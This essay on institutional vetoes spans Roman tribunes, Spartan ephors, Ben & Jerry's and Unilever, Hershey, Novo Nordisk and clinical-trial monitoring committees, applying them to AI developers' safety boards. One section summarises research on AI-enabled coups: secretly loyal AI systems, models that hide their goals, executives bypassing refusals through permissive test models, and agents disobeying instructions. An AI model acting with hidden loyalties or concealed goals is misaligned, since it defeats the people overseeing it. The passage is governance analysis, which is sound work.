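Consuls usually gave way to tribunes. Polybius, a Greek historian who lived in Rome in the second century BC, wrote that one tribune's objection could stop the Senate from passing a decree or even from meeting. In 138 BC, according to an ancient summary of Livy's history, tribunes imprisoned both consuls, one of whom was Publius Scipio Nasica, for refusing to let each tribune exempt ten men from military service. The consuls may well have had the better case, since the tribunes seem to have wanted favours for their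 friends.

Five years later the tribune Tiberius Gracchus proposed to limit how much public land one person could occupy and give the surplus to poor citizens. Another tribune, Marcus Octavius, vetoed the bill. Plutarch, who wrote more than two centuries later, says Gracchus pleaded with Octavius, offered to cover his losses and then suspended public business. When Octavius still refused, Gracchus asked the assembly to remove him from office. Seventeen of its 35 voting groups had voted against Octavius when Gracchus paused the vote and begged him once more to give in. Octavius refused, and the eighteenth group's vote gave the majority needed to remove him.

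Sacrosanctity did little to protect Octavius, because the people who were supposed to defend him wanted the land. The rule was also less clear than it had seemed, since tribunes could veto anything, but Polybius says that they must always do what the people decide. Modern historians disagree about who broke with custom. Theodor Mommsen treated the deposition as a revolutionary act, whereas Ernst Badian, in *Tiberius Gracchus and the Beginning of the Roman Revolution* (1972), put more of the responsibility on Octavius for maintaining his veto against such a clear popular majority.

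Gracchus then sought a second term, and his opponents accused him of wanting to be king. The consul in Rome refused to use force against him. Scipio Nasica, who was now the chief priest, called on other senators to follow him, and they and their attendants beat Gracchus to death along with more than 300 of his supporters, by Plutarch's count. Plutarch blamed the anger of the rich. The historian Jerzy Linderski argues that Nasica presented the killing as a religious act against a would-be tyrant, which would explain why he covered his head with his toga. Gracchus had already shown that a tribune could lose his protection if enough people thought he had misused his office.

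### Sulla, Caesar and the army

Armies greatly weakened the tribunes' position. In 88 BC a tribune, Publius Sulpicius, carried a law that transferred command of a war in the east from the consul Sulla to his rival Marius. Sulla marched on Rome, and his men hunted Sulpicius down and killed him. Muthoo and Shepsle attribute the march to Sulla's long quarrel with the Senate, but the Greek historian Appian traces it to Sulpicius's law. Appian also says that all but one of Sulla's senior officers left rather than attack their own city. Their refusal didn't stop Sulla, because the soldiers stayed. They expected plunder in the east and feared that Marius would take other men instead.

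Sulla later became dictator and barred former tribunes from higher office, which made the tribunate unattractive to ambitious men. He also restricted the tribunes' power to propose laws, but it is unclear how far he limited their veto. Julius Caesar wrote that Sulla had left it alone, but Cicero mentions a tribune who was on trial for using it against Sulla's law. A law of 75 BC lifted the bar on higher office, and in 70 BC the consuls Pompey and Crassus, who had both fought for Sulla, restored the tribunes' remaining powers.

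Late in 50 BC, according to Appian, the Roman Senate voted 370 to 22 for both Caesar and Pompey to disarm, but nobody carried this out. A few weeks later, in January 49 BC, two tribunes, Mark Antony and Quintus Cassius, vetoed a decree that would have made Caesar give up his army by a fixed date. The Senate then passed an emergency decree over their objections, and the two tribunes fled to Caesar. He crossed the Rubicon, the river at the edge of his province, and told his soldiers that he was defending the tribunes' rights. About three months later a tribune named Metellus tried to stop him from taking money out of the treasury, and Plutarch says that Caesar threatened to kill him.

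Caesar's treatment of Metellus suggests that he used the veto mainly as a slogan. The Roman biographer Suetonius called it a pretext and listed other possible motives, including fear of prosecution once Caesar lost his command. Muthoo and Shepsle accept the prosecution explanation, but the historian Robert Morstein-Marx doubts it. Erich Gruen, in *The Last Generation of the Roman Republic* (1974), argued that the Republic was still working and that the war was not inevitable.

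Whichever motive mattered most, Caesar seems to have thought that obeying would cost him nearly everything he had won. *Creating a Self-Stabilizing Constitution* (Jacobi, Mittal and Weingast, 2015) argues that lasting constitutions keep the stakes of politics low and give citizens clear points to coordinate around. Rome had a clear rule about tribunes, but by 49 BC the stakes for the leading generals were enormous.

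### Sparta's ephors

Sparta had two hereditary kings and five ephors, officials whom the citizens elected for a year. The ephors could fine the kings, arrest them or put them on trial. In 418 BC, after King Agis II let an enemy army escape, the Spartans came close to fining him 100,000 drachmas and demolishing his house, according to Thucydides. They settled for assigning him ten advisers. In 395 BC a court condemned King Pausanias to death for arriving late at a battle, and he spent the rest of his life in exile.

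Xenophon, an Athenian who knew Sparta well, writes that its king and ephors exchanged oaths every month. The king swore to rule according to the laws, and the ephors swore on the city's behalf to keep his throne secure as long as he did. This arrangement seems well suited to solving Weingast's problem, because everyone regularly heard what the king had promised and that the city's support depended on it.

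The bargain between Sparta's kings and ephors broke down in the third century BC, when a few families had come to own most of the land. King Agis IV, who wanted to cancel debts and redistribute land, drove a hostile board of ephors from office. He lost power soon afterwards, and in 241 BC a new board had him executed. In 227 BC another reforming king, Cleomenes III, sent men to kill the ephors at dinner. Four died and one escaped. Cleomenes then abolished the office and banished eighty citizens.

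Before he attacked the ephors, Cleomenes took his likely opponents among the citizens on campaign and marched them around Arcadia, a neighbouring region, until they asked to stay behind and rest. He then returned to Sparta with mercenaries, whom he paid. Plutarch, the source for this account, drew heavily on Phylarchus, a historian who admired Cleomenes. Polybius, who came from a city that Cleomenes had sacked, called him a tyrant. Cleomenes' motive is less clear than his method, and historians still disagree about whether he removed the ephors to help poor Spartans, to rebuild the army or to rule alone.

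### What separated obeyed vetoes from broken ones

| Conflict | People whose support mattered | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Tribunes against the consuls, 138 BC | The consuls' attendants and the citizens | Let the tribunes jail the consuls |
| Gracchus against Octavius, 133 BC | Voters in the assembly | Removed the veto holder |
| Sulla against Sulpicius, 88 BC | Officers and soldiers | Most senior officers left, but the soldiers marched |
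| Caesar against the Senate, 49 BC | Soldiers | Nearly all followed Caesar |
| Cleomenes against the ephors, 227 BC | Mercenaries | Followed the king |

In these cases, the veto held when the people who could have broken it had little to gain, and it failed when they expected land, plunder or pay. Visibility also helped, because Romans would have recognised an attack on a tribune at once, but it could not save Octavius from voters who knew they were acting against one. The legal strength of the veto did not decide any of the outcomes, since tribunes were sacrosanct in both 138 and 133 BC.

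The veto holders who lost had also usually given the other side no acceptable way to comply. Octavius offered Gracchus no smaller reform, and the Senate of 49 BC offered Caesar no terms that he trusted. By contrast, a consul who lost an argument over recruits could serve out his year and then govern a province. This suggests that a committee that asks for another month of tests is much less likely to face open conflict than one that tries to end a chief executive's career.

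These cases are a biased sample because ancient writers recorded the dramatic conflicts and mostly ignored the quiet ones. The tribunes' veto therefore probably worked more often than the table suggests. The tribunate had also lasted well over three centuries, by its traditional founding date, when Gracchus deposed Octavius. By comparison, Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast (2012) estimate that democratic constitutions adopted between 1789 and 2005 have a half-life of sixteen years.

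Unlike ancient states, companies have courts above them. If two people both claim to be chief executive of a Delaware company, the Court of Chancery can decide which of them holds the office. Banks, landlords and cloud providers then know whose instructions to follow, so the ruling partly serves the purpose that the plebeians' oath served in Rome. An executive has no army with which to resist the ruling, and ignoring it would risk punishment for contempt of court.

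A court can't make people stay in their jobs, and OpenAI's staff broke no law by threatening to leave in November 2023. Employees can therefore defeat a veto body's lawful decision without defying a court, and company law gives the body little protection against that. They can also defend a decision by refusing to carry out a launch that the body has forbidden.

### When AI does the staff's work

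Refusal has force only while the executive needs the people who refuse. Even dictators today depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, which spreads power through society. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this dependence. Their report is mainly about seizing power over a country, but they count the leaders of AI companies among the people most likely to try. They also note that a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup if the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. Davidson, a researcher at the Forethought institute, begins an interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), with how coups work without AI.

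The report describes three dangers. First, a leader could replace staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to him alone. Second, he could give AI systems secret loyalties, which they would pass on as they helped build their successors. Researchers have already built demonstration models that hide their real goals until they can act on them. Third, a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them for hacking, weapons design or political strategy.

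In the two-team example, replacing the second team with an AI system that always obeys makes p zero, so the first team gains nothing by refusing. In Myerson's model, the ruler's income of 100 is worth 1,000 to him if he can win half his fights without captains, and paying captains would only reduce that. Myerson notes that a leader who could replace any captain at no cost would have no reason to pay any of them. He would also have no reason to keep a council to reassure them.

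A veto that depends on employees refusing to work can weaken long before the last employee leaves. If a company of 800 people needs 500 of them to launch a model, 301 refusals will stop it. If AI systems do enough of the work that only 100 people are needed, stopping the launch takes 701 refusals. The remaining employees may also be the ones management trusts most. The board also loses informants when AI systems replace employees. OpenAI's directors learned a good deal about Altman in 2023 from his own executives, and an AI system loyal to the chief executive would not bring complaints to the board.

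AI systems can refuse too. Developers already train models to reject requests for help with building a bomb, and they could train them to reject orders that break a veto. This would strengthen the committee, because p would be close to 1 and the first team could refuse with confidence. The system would have no job or bonus at stake. But the developer's own staff would have to train it, and they might later retrain it or add exceptions if the chief executive ordered them to.

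Developers also make test versions of their models that rarely refuse anything, and an executive with access to one could get round the refusals. Some readers of the report therefore suggested that developers stop making general-purpose versions of these test models, and instead adapt a model for each test and delete it afterwards. Others worried instead that a powerful system that holds firmly to its values might also resist correction if those values turned out to be wrong.

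Another objection is that measures against human coups could increase the risk of AI systems seizing power, which many researchers consider the worse outcome. But the two dangers overlap. Most human staff would oppose a leader who plans a coup, so he can't rely on them to watch his AI systems and has to trust the systems. Audits for hidden loyalties and records of what AI agents do would help against both dangers. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend such measures but admit that a powerful leader might remove many of them while seizing power. They hope that leaders will agree to strong protections while nobody knows who would benefit from a coup.

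The argument is weaker for a single company than for a state. A chief executive with no human staff would still need electricity, chips, customers and a bank account, and a court could order other people to cut him off. To ignore the court, he would need something like control of the police or the army. The paper describes a route to that control, in which secretly loyal AI systems spread from a developer into the military, but governments would have to deploy them widely without finding the hidden loyalty. A company's internal veto could fail much earlier, because an executive who wants to launch a model next week only has to do without the engineers who object.

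This can also happen without anyone planning it. In an interview recorded in December 2025, Hadshar warned that gradual changes, such as growing economic inequality, could concentrate power as dangerously as a deliberate coup. An AI developer might automate its testing and deployment just to save money, then discover during a dispute over a launch that its staff can no longer stop it.

The Hugging Face attack showed that AI agents may not follow instructions, so an executive who relied on them to bypass his staff might find that they disobeyed him too. The safety committee would then have to stop the agents as well as the executive, with fewer people to help.

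## Company precedents: Ben & Jerry's, Hershey and Novo Nordisk

An owner can often get around a veto without defying it, by selling, splitting or rearranging the business until the veto covers little that matters. Unilever, the consumer goods group, did this at Ben & Jerry's, a Vermont ice cream maker whose independent board began a public fight with Unilever in 2021. The case is also the main evidence for Fried and Reiter's claim that mission guardians can do too much.

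### The bargain of 2000

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in 1978 and used it to support progressive causes as well as to make money. By 1999 its share price had fallen by nearly half from its peak, which attracted buyers. Unilever bought the company in 2000. To get the deal, it agreed to leave some decisions to a board it could not choose.

Ben & Jerry's board had eleven seats. Unilever filled two, one of them with the chief executive. The other nine belonged to "Class I" directors. They elected their own successors, and only a majority of them could remove a Class I director.

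| Subject | Who was responsible |
|---|---|
| Choosing the chief executive | Unilever, after consulting members of the board |
| Finance and operations | Unilever and the chief executive |
| Social mission | The board, working with the chief executive |
| Integrity of the brand | The board, which could block a trademark licence that a majority reasonably judged to be inconsistent with it |
| Charitable donations | The board |
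| Everything else | Unilever |

Ben & Jerry's social mission was narrower than the company's reputation suggests. The contracts listed eleven priorities, mostly sustainability, charitable giving, support for nonprofits and cooperatives, and opposition to genetically modified ingredients and to a growth hormone for dairy cows. The mission could evolve only in keeping with its history. The charter called it "progressive" and "nonpartisan".

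Under this division, both sides could claim authority over licensing a trademark abroad, because it is a commercial decision and also a use of the brand. OpenAI's safety committee has a similar problem with decisions that involve both safety and revenue. The Ben & Jerry's board also had no staff of its own. Everyone at the company answered to the chief executive, so the directors could forbid a licence but couldn't post a statement on the company's website without his cooperation.

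### Two decades of private settlement

For about twenty years the directors and Unilever kept their disputes private. In 2008 the chief executive proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. The directors objected that this would devastate the local economy and betray the social mission, and by their account Unilever gave way. The contracts left operational matters such as factories to Unilever, so the directors seem to have won more than they were entitled to.

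They could do so because an owner compares two costs. Let D be the cost of accepting the board's objection and C the cost of getting round it, including lawsuits and damage to the brand. The owner gives way if

D < C.

Suppose closing a factory would save its owner $20 million, but a public fight with the board would cost him $50 million in lost sales. He keeps the factory open, even if the contracts let him close it. If keeping it open would cost him $500 million, he fights, even if the contracts favour the board. Strong legal rights help a veto body by raising the owner's cost of a fight, but they can't make that cost unlimited.

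Private bargaining probably also kept D low, because Unilever could make a concession without having to defend it to politicians or stockholders. We have little evidence about how well private bargaining worked. The Waterbury story comes from a complaint the board filed fourteen years later, and the directors had at times considered suing Unilever well before 2021.

### The decision on sales in Israeli settlements

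Avi Zinger, an Israeli businessman, had made and sold Ben & Jerry's ice cream under licence since the late 1980s, including in territory that Israel occupied in 1967. Activists began pressing the Ben & Jerry's board to end sales there around 2014. In July 2020 the board, which Anuradha Mittal had chaired since 2018, told management to plan for ending them. That October the company amended the licence to exclude the occupied territories, but Zinger kept selling there. According to Fried and Reiter, Israeli law forbids a company to refuse customers because of where they live.

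On 19 July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that selling in the occupied territories was inconsistent with its values and that it would not renew Zinger's licence when it expired at the end of 2022. Against the board's wishes, the chief executive had inserted a sentence saying the company would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The directors told NBC News that the statement didn't reflect their position and accused Unilever of violating the acquisition agreement.

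Fried and Reiter argue that the directors exceeded their powers, because the conflict was not part of the company's historical mission and taking a position on it was hardly nonpartisan. They also point out that in 2000 Ben & Jerry's agreed to help Unilever get the right to do business in Israel. The directors could answer that the contracts expressly let them block licences that harmed the brand's integrity. The directors' first lawsuit was settled without a ruling on who was right.

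### What the decision cost Unilever

After the political and legal reaction, Unilever stood to lose far more by accepting the board's decision than by keeping a factory open. The US State Department rejected the boycott movement against Israel, and seven Republican senators asked Unilever to reverse the decision. More than thirty states already had laws against investing in or doing business with companies that boycotted Israel, and at least six ordered their pension funds to sell their Unilever holdings. Zinger sued in the United States, customers brought class actions in Israel, and Israel's competition authority opened an investigation.

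The financial damage is harder to measure than Fried and Reiter imply. They say a sudden fall in Unilever's share price cut almost $10 billion from its market value of about $150 billion. But Unilever published disappointing results in the same week, and at least one report at the time blamed rising commodity prices. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, puts the loss at $20 to $26 billion over the following months, a period that leaves even more room for other causes.

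The states' sales were small by comparison. New York's pension fund held $111 million of Unilever stock, less than a tenth of 1% of the company. By Gioino's figures, all the states together sold almost $1 billion, still under 1%. Fried and Reiter also mention that Unilever's chief executive, Alan Jope, left during the dispute. Reuters linked his departure to a failed attempt to buy part of the drug company GSK and to the arrival of activist investor Nelson Peltz. Peltz had told Jope to end the boycott, but his fund's business is buying into companies that perform poorly.

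The decision harmed Unilever, but nobody has shown that it cost billions. The most lasting damage may have been legal. In March 2025 Unilever said it or Ben & Jerry's was still on the boycott lists of at least nine states.

### Unilever's way round the board

In June 2022 Unilever settled with Zinger by giving him everything he needed to permanently sell the ice cream in Israel and the occupied territories, including the right to use the brand's name in Hebrew and Arabic. He no longer needed a licence, so the board could not block sales by refusing one.

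The directors sued within days and settled in December 2022 in return for money for causes they supported. Unilever promised two payments of $2.5 million each to human rights and humanitarian groups that Mittal would choose, subject to Unilever's reasonable consent. Under a later amendment, it also promised $2 million a year for at least ten years to buy Palestinian almonds or otherwise benefit the farmers. The directors did not stop the sales, but they obtained promises worth at least $25 million in total.

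That settlement soon led to new disputes. Unilever rejected Mittal's first choice of recipients, and an arbitrator found the refusal reasonable. In November 2024 the directors sued again, alleging that Unilever had missed payments and blocked four attempts to speak about the conflict. They later added claims that Unilever had suppressed criticism of Donald Trump and ousted a chief executive who supported the company's activism. Unilever denied censorship and said the chief executive had resigned voluntarily.

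The owner also cut off funding to the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, a charity that was receiving about $5 million a year from the company. Fried and Reiter date the cutoff to June 2025, when Unilever said that the trustees had resisted basic oversight. Vermont Business Magazine's *Ben & Jerry's Foundation suspends operations after funding cutoff by Unilever/Magnum* (2026) dates the decision to April and reports that the foundation will suspend operations on 31 December 2026 unless a court helps it. Greenfield left the company in September 2025, saying that the independence Unilever had guaranteed was gone.

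### The spin-off and the new directors

In December 2025 Unilever completed the separation of its ice cream brands into a new listed company, Magnum. Unilever kept 19.9% of Magnum, according to Marrow's *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company*, so it would still bear about a fifth of any loss that Ben & Jerry's board caused Magnum. This contradicts Fried and Reiter's claim that the separation shields Unilever from ever being harmed by the board again. The board also may not have been the main reason for the separation, which covered much larger brands.

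Magnum then changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit Class I directors to nine years, a step Unilever had not taken in 25 years. The limit counted time already served, which disqualified Mittal and two others. Magnum also required directors to sign its code of conduct. The remaining Class I directors resigned rather than sign, and by late January 2026 only the owner's two appointees were left.

The former directors challenged the new rules in their existing lawsuit. Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026) reports that in August a federal judge dismissed seven of their ten claims and part of an eighth. He held that the 2000 merger agreement did not let the Class I directors or the foundation sue on the company's behalf, including over who sits on the board. The directors may still contest the new eligibility rules and, in their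 own names, the missed payments. The board's founders had spelled out its powers in detail but apparently had not secured its right to defend them in court.

Five days later Ben & Jerry's (2026) announced three new Class I directors, all with backgrounds in civil rights or social justice. The 2000 charter let only Class I directors elect new ones, and none were left, so it is unclear who had the right to fill the seats. Cohen says Magnum had no power to appoint them. A Ben & Jerry's spokeswoman replied that Magnum had played no part, according to Nieuws.nl's *Oprichter Ben & Jerry's niet blij met nieuwe directeuren ijsmerk*. Wells-Spackman (2026) reports in *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga* that the company also plans to replace the foundation entirely.

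Mass resignation is especially dangerous for a body that chooses its own members, because it may leave nobody entitled to choose replacements. The boards of OpenAI's Foundation and Anthropic's trust also choose their own successors.

It is too early to say whether Magnum has captured the new board. Cohen claims the brand has gone quiet under Magnum. The company replied, in Food Processing's *While Ben Cohen Continues To Fight* (2026), that it had recently taken stands on immigration enforcement and voting rights and run a campaign in Washington called "Fudge Fascism". Magnum evidently tolerates a good deal of activism, but a harder test would be whether the new directors insist on something it opposes, such as a statement on Gaza.

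Magnum has called Mittal "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional", according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026). Mittal is suing both companies for defamation and says they vilified her for supporting Palestinian rights. Cohen and Greenfield want to move the business into employee ownership. Magnum would have to agree, and it says the brand is not for sale, according to Mint's *Ben & Jerry's founders explore deal to separate ice cream brand from Magnum*. Cohen was still campaigning against Magnum in early December, when Brady (2026) published *The CEO running Ben & Jerry's while its cofounder campaigns against the owner*.

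### The argument that guardians do too much

Fried and Reiter use this case and OpenAI's dismissal of Altman to argue against mission guardians in general. Fried discloses that he gave expert evidence in a private arbitration related to one of the disputes the paper covers, but he doesn't say which dispute or for which side. His involvement is no reason to reject the argument, but the paper favours Unilever on the contested question of the board's powers and takes many of its facts from Unilever's court filings.

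Fried and Reiter call guardians "agents without principals" because investors can neither elect nor dismiss them. Magnum's removal of Mittal seems to contradict this. Fried and Reiter reply that the removal may prove unlawful, and that for more than four years everyone had behaved as if the directors could not be removed. OpenAI's guardians also answer, in principle, to two attorneys general. It is more accurate to say that guardians are accountable to someone, but are held to account slowly and rarely.

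Fried and Reiter's next premise is that no company can tie guardians' pay to their mission. This is one reason other critics expect guardians to do too little. Fried and Reiter conclude more broadly that nothing reliably motivates guardians to pursue their mission, so guardians may also spend the company's money on a gesture that defeats it. They suggest that the Ben & Jerry's directors either misjudged their own power or cared more about taking a stand than about succeeding.

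The premise is sound, but it isn't enough to support their conclusion. Judges don't earn bonuses for good rulings either, and many do the job well. But judges have to publish their reasons, and a higher court can reverse them. A veto body that works in secret with no one above it lacks both safeguards. It could at least publish its reasons without giving investors any power over it.

Fried and Reiter conclude from these premises that guardians may cause "double trouble", harming investors while achieving the opposite of what the guardians wanted. They accept that harm to investors isn't a failure by itself. A board that blocks a dangerous and profitable model is supposed to cost investors money, and OpenAI had warned its early investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". Unilever accepted the independent board when it bought Ben & Jerry's. The argument therefore depends on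 whether the guardians set back their own missions.

The Ben & Jerry's directors probably ended up worse off. Before July 2021, Zinger held a licence that the board could hope to end. A year later he held permanent rights. Those rights did not include the English trademarks, and the directors won money for Palestinian farmers, so they arguably put some distance between the brand and the sales. But they went to court to stop the transfer, which suggests that they saw it as a defeat. This was only one decision, and a full account of the board would also have to include the Waterbury factory and whatever else it quietly obtained in twenty years.

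The claim about OpenAI is weaker. Fried told Gioino that safety there seems to have suffered overall, because Altman is still in charge while the directors and leading researchers who worried most about safety are gone. Nobody knows what would have happened if the board had done nothing. By its members' account, Altman was already trying to remove one of them. Less than a year after the crisis, OpenAI also made its safety committee independent of management and gave it the power to delay releases, though the crisis may not have been the reason.

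Even if both cases count as failures, two are very few. If such arrangements failed only half the time, there would still be a one in four chance that the first two both failed. Ben & Jerry's also went 21 years without an open breakdown and OpenAI's for-profit arm went four, or two breakdowns in about 25 company-years. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that guardians might work well elsewhere, even indefinitely. Their evidence supports a warning about what can go wrong, but an AI developer can't use it to estimate how likely that is.

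If only one or two developers have guardians, competitors without them will take up whatever the guardians refuse. Ben & Jerry's board withdrew its consent, but the ice cream stayed on sale under another owner. A release veto may achieve just as little if a rival launches an equally dangerous model a month later. A veto is more useful if the danger is specific to one model, such as a flaw that another month of testing would fix.

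### For and against an investor override

Fried and Reiter's remedy is an investor override like Anthropic's. Fried expects guardians who know they can be overridden to back off when investors really dislike their plans. He told Gioino that guardians can push the company in a certain direction "but they can't go too far". He also admits that Anthropic's version is untested.

The paper accepts that the same rule makes guardians less able to protect the public. Suppose that stopping a release is worth 1 to a trustee and that all her future influence is worth 4. If investors respond with an override, the release goes ahead and she loses the future influence as well. With q as the chance of an override, she blocks the release only if

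(1 − q) − 4q > 0,

so q must be below 20%. The trouble is that q depends on how much money the veto costs investors, and a release can be extremely profitable and extremely dangerous at once. She may stop a dubious product that nobody will miss but let through the model that worries her most. A high threshold for the override reduces this problem because it keeps q low.

Guardians might be safer with an override that takes 85% of the votes than with no override, provided that the contracts also block easier ways around them. Fried and Reiter don't emphasise this advantage. Investors at Ben & Jerry's had no override, but the Class I directors still weren't protected. Unilever transferred the Israeli business and cut off the foundation's money, and Magnum rewrote the bylaws. In each case, a single owner made the decision without needing a supermajority.

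For an AI developer, those routes would include moving a model to a sister company that the safety committee doesn't oversee, licensing it to a partner, or cutting the testing budget. OpenAI's Foundation can veto major transactions, which should block some of these routes. The 2000 agreement also forbade Unilever to keep the Ben & Jerry's board from meeting its obligations, but such a general promise is hard to enforce without a clear right to sue.

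### Hershey and the attorney general

Some companies have had self-appointed controllers for decades without a similar breakdown. At the Hershey Company, the American chocolate maker, a charitable trust that supports a school for poor children holds about 80% of the votes and chooses every director, and the trustees choose their own successors. Fried and Reiter argue that Hershey's record should not reassure investors in OpenAI. Hershey's trustees need the company's profits to pay for the school, so what is good for investors is usually good for the mission, whereas OpenAI's mission may require giving up profit.

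The distinction is sensible, but shared interests didn't prevent a conflict in 2002. That July, the trustees announced that they might sell their controlling stake in Hershey to diversify, because more than half of the trust's wealth was in the company's stock. The share price jumped. Employees and residents of Hershey, Pennsylvania, the town that the company's founder had built around his factory, protested because they feared that a buyer would close plants.

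Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, supervised charities in the state and was running for governor. He asked a local court to stop the sale of Hershey because it could harm the community, and in early September the court issued a preliminary injunction. Two weeks later the trustees considered an offer of about $12.5 billion from Wrigley, the chewing gum company, and voted ten to seven to abandon the sale.

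Guardians and investors weren't in conflict here, because the school and investors both stood to gain financially from a sale. A public official stopped them on behalf of people the trust had not been set up to serve. The legal scholars Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff, whose 2008 study Fried and Reiter cite, estimated that the intervention cost Hershey's stockholders nearly $2.7 billion in lost gains, about $850 million of it borne by the trust. These figures leave out the value of the jobs a buyer might have cut. Pennsylvania's legislature gave those jobs more weight, and later in 2002 it passed a law requiring trustees in this position to consider a sale's effect on the community.

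The attorneys general of California and Delaware have a similar role at OpenAI. They may step in if the Foundation neglects its mission, which gives the public some protection against a captured board. But they are elected, and may also care about local jobs, the next election or a popular product. OpenAI's vague duty to benefit humanity leaves more room for such motives than the Hershey trust's duty to fund a school. Hershey's trustees had a clear mission and control of the company, and a court still stopped them within two months.

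### Novo Nordisk's new board

The Novo Nordisk Foundation is closer to Anthropic's trust, because it appoints a majority of the company's directors. Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of Ozempic and Wegovy, has public stockholders, but the foundation holds about three-quarters of the votes with little more than a quarter of the shares. The foundation's first stated objective is to provide a stable basis for the company's business and research, and it also funds medical science and humanitarian work. Like Hershey's trust, it benefits when the company does well.

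In 2025 the Novo Nordisk Foundation used its power over the company's board on a scale that neither Anthropic's trust nor OpenAI's Foundation has attempted. Novo Nordisk had been losing ground to Eli Lilly, and its share price had fallen by more than half from its 2024 peak. In May the company announced that its chief executive, Lars Fruergaard Jørgensen, would leave. In October the board and the foundation disclosed that they could not agree on how quickly and how extensively to change the board's membership. The chairman, Helge Lund, and six other independent directors then declined to stand for re-election. At a special meeting in November, the foundation used its votes to install its own chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, a former chief executive of the company, as the new chairman.

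The change held, although many investors disliked it. The old directors had nothing to gain by staying, because everybody knew the foundation had enough votes to remove them. The foundation had its own candidates ready, and its chairman was already well known to the staff. OpenAI's directors in 2023 had an equally clear legal right to act, but they had no committed successor and no explanation that employees could accept. The foundation's task was also easier because it wanted a more successful company, which didn't require anyone to give up profit for a mission.

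After the foundation won, the same man chaired both the foundation and the company it owned, so the foundation had fewer independent people to tell it if its strategy was wrong. OpenAI's two boards have a comparable overlap.

The early results don't show whether the foundation was right. In February 2026 the company forecast that its sales would fall 5% to 13% that year, and its shares dropped sharply. Competition and lower American prices explain much of that forecast, and both problems began under the old board. Drug development takes years, so for much of the new directors' first terms the company will be selling medicines that their predecessors chose.

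## Halting powers in clinical trials and spaceflight

A drug company such as Novo Nordisk must test a new medicine on patients before selling it, and in a large trial a committee of outsiders usually checks at intervals whether the trial should continue. These committees make that decision routinely, under rules that statisticians and regulators have refined since the 1960s, while safety committees at AI developers have little experience of stopping anything.

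### Outsiders who know more than the company

If a trial compares death rates, its sponsor (the company or public agency responsible for it) normally appoints a data monitoring committee of doctors and statisticians who have no other role in the trial. Advisers to the US government's heart institute proposed such committees in 1967 because people who have designed a trial may struggle to judge its results objectively. *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006), guidance from the American drug regulator, the FDA, describes how the committees should work. The FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), still a draft in July 2026, will replace it once final.

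In most of these trials, the patients, their doctors and the sponsor don't know who is getting the new drug. A statistician who does know, ideally from outside the company, prepares two reports. The open report covers matters such as enrolment and dropouts, and the sponsor may discuss it with the committee. The closed report compares deaths and side effects in the two groups, and only the committee and the statistician see it. After a private session, the committee tells the sponsor to continue, change, pause or stop the trial. Usually it says to continue as planned, and the sponsor learns nothing more.

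The committee therefore knows more than the company about whether the drug is harming people. OpenAI's safety committee is in nearly the opposite position, since it learns about a model from the people who want to release it. Not seeing the results also helps the company, because its executives can't mislead investors about them and can change the trial's design without anyone suspecting that they are steering it towards a good result.

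The committees aren't fully independent, because the sponsor usually chooses and pays the members. *Protecting Clinical Trial Participants and Protecting Data Integrity* (Ellenberg, 2012) describes a committee whose chair had substantial financial ties to the maker of Vioxx, a painkiller the company later withdrew because of heart risks. Nobody can prove whether those ties affected how he read the data.

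### Why an early halt needs stronger evidence

A committee that looks at the data repeatedly has several chances to mistake chance variation for a real effect. If a drug does nothing, a single test at the usual standard will still find an effect 5% of the time. *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing* found that stopping at the first result to meet that standard raises this error rate above 8% with two looks and above 11% with four.

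Sponsors and committees deal with this by agreeing on a stopping boundary before the first look. A common choice is the O'Brien–Fleming boundary, which two statisticians proposed in 1979. It uses a z-score, the difference between the groups divided by its standard error, which measures how much the difference would typically vary by chance. With K equally spaced looks, the score needed at look k is

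z = C√(K/k),

where C is a constant that keeps the overall error rate at 5%. For four looks C is about 2.02.

Suppose a trial has two groups of equal size and will run until 400 patients have died. The z-score is roughly the difference in deaths between the groups divided by the square root of the total deaths so far.

| Deaths so far | z-score needed to stop | Chance of so large a gap if the drug does nothing | Smallest split that is enough |
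|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.05 | 0.005% | 71 to 29 |
| 200 | 2.86 | 0.4% | 121 to 79 |
| 300 | 2.34 | 1.9% | 171 to 129 |
| 400 | 2.02 | 4.3% | 221 to 179 |

The boundary requires the same gap of about 41 deaths at every look (42 in the table, because two groups with an even total can't differ by an odd number). After 100 deaths, one group must have more than twice as many as the other, but after 400, a difference of less than a quarter is enough. At the first look, a split of 60 to 40 would have been enough under an ordinary test.

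Early results deserve this suspicion. *Adaptive designs in randomized clinical trials* applied such boundaries to data from a completed trial in multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. After a third of the expected events, patients on the treatment were getting worse or dying at 0.73 times the rate in the comparison group. The boundary for stopping at that point was 0.52, so the trial would have continued. After two-thirds of the events, the ratio had risen to 0.87, which cut the apparent benefit by about half.

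The boundary for stopping a trial early requires strong evidence of benefit because a false success could put a useless drug on the market. FDA considers it usually appropriate to stop for harm on weaker evidence. It therefore wants the committee to know which group is getting the new drug, since a difference between the groups that would justify stopping if the drug looks dangerous may not justify it if the drug looks good. Boundaries are also guidelines, so a committee may let a trial run past one if, say, the drug is clearly saving lives but an unexpected side effect has appeared.

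### Torcetrapib

Pfizer developed torcetrapib to raise HDL, the "good" cholesterol. In the drug's largest trial, 15,067 patients at high risk of heart disease received either torcetrapib with Lipitor, an established drug, or Lipitor alone. The monitoring committee reviewed serious events every month. As late as the start of November 2006, it told Pfizer there was no reason to stop, according to Medical Xpress' *Major paper informs debate on use of good cholesterol raising drugs* (2007).

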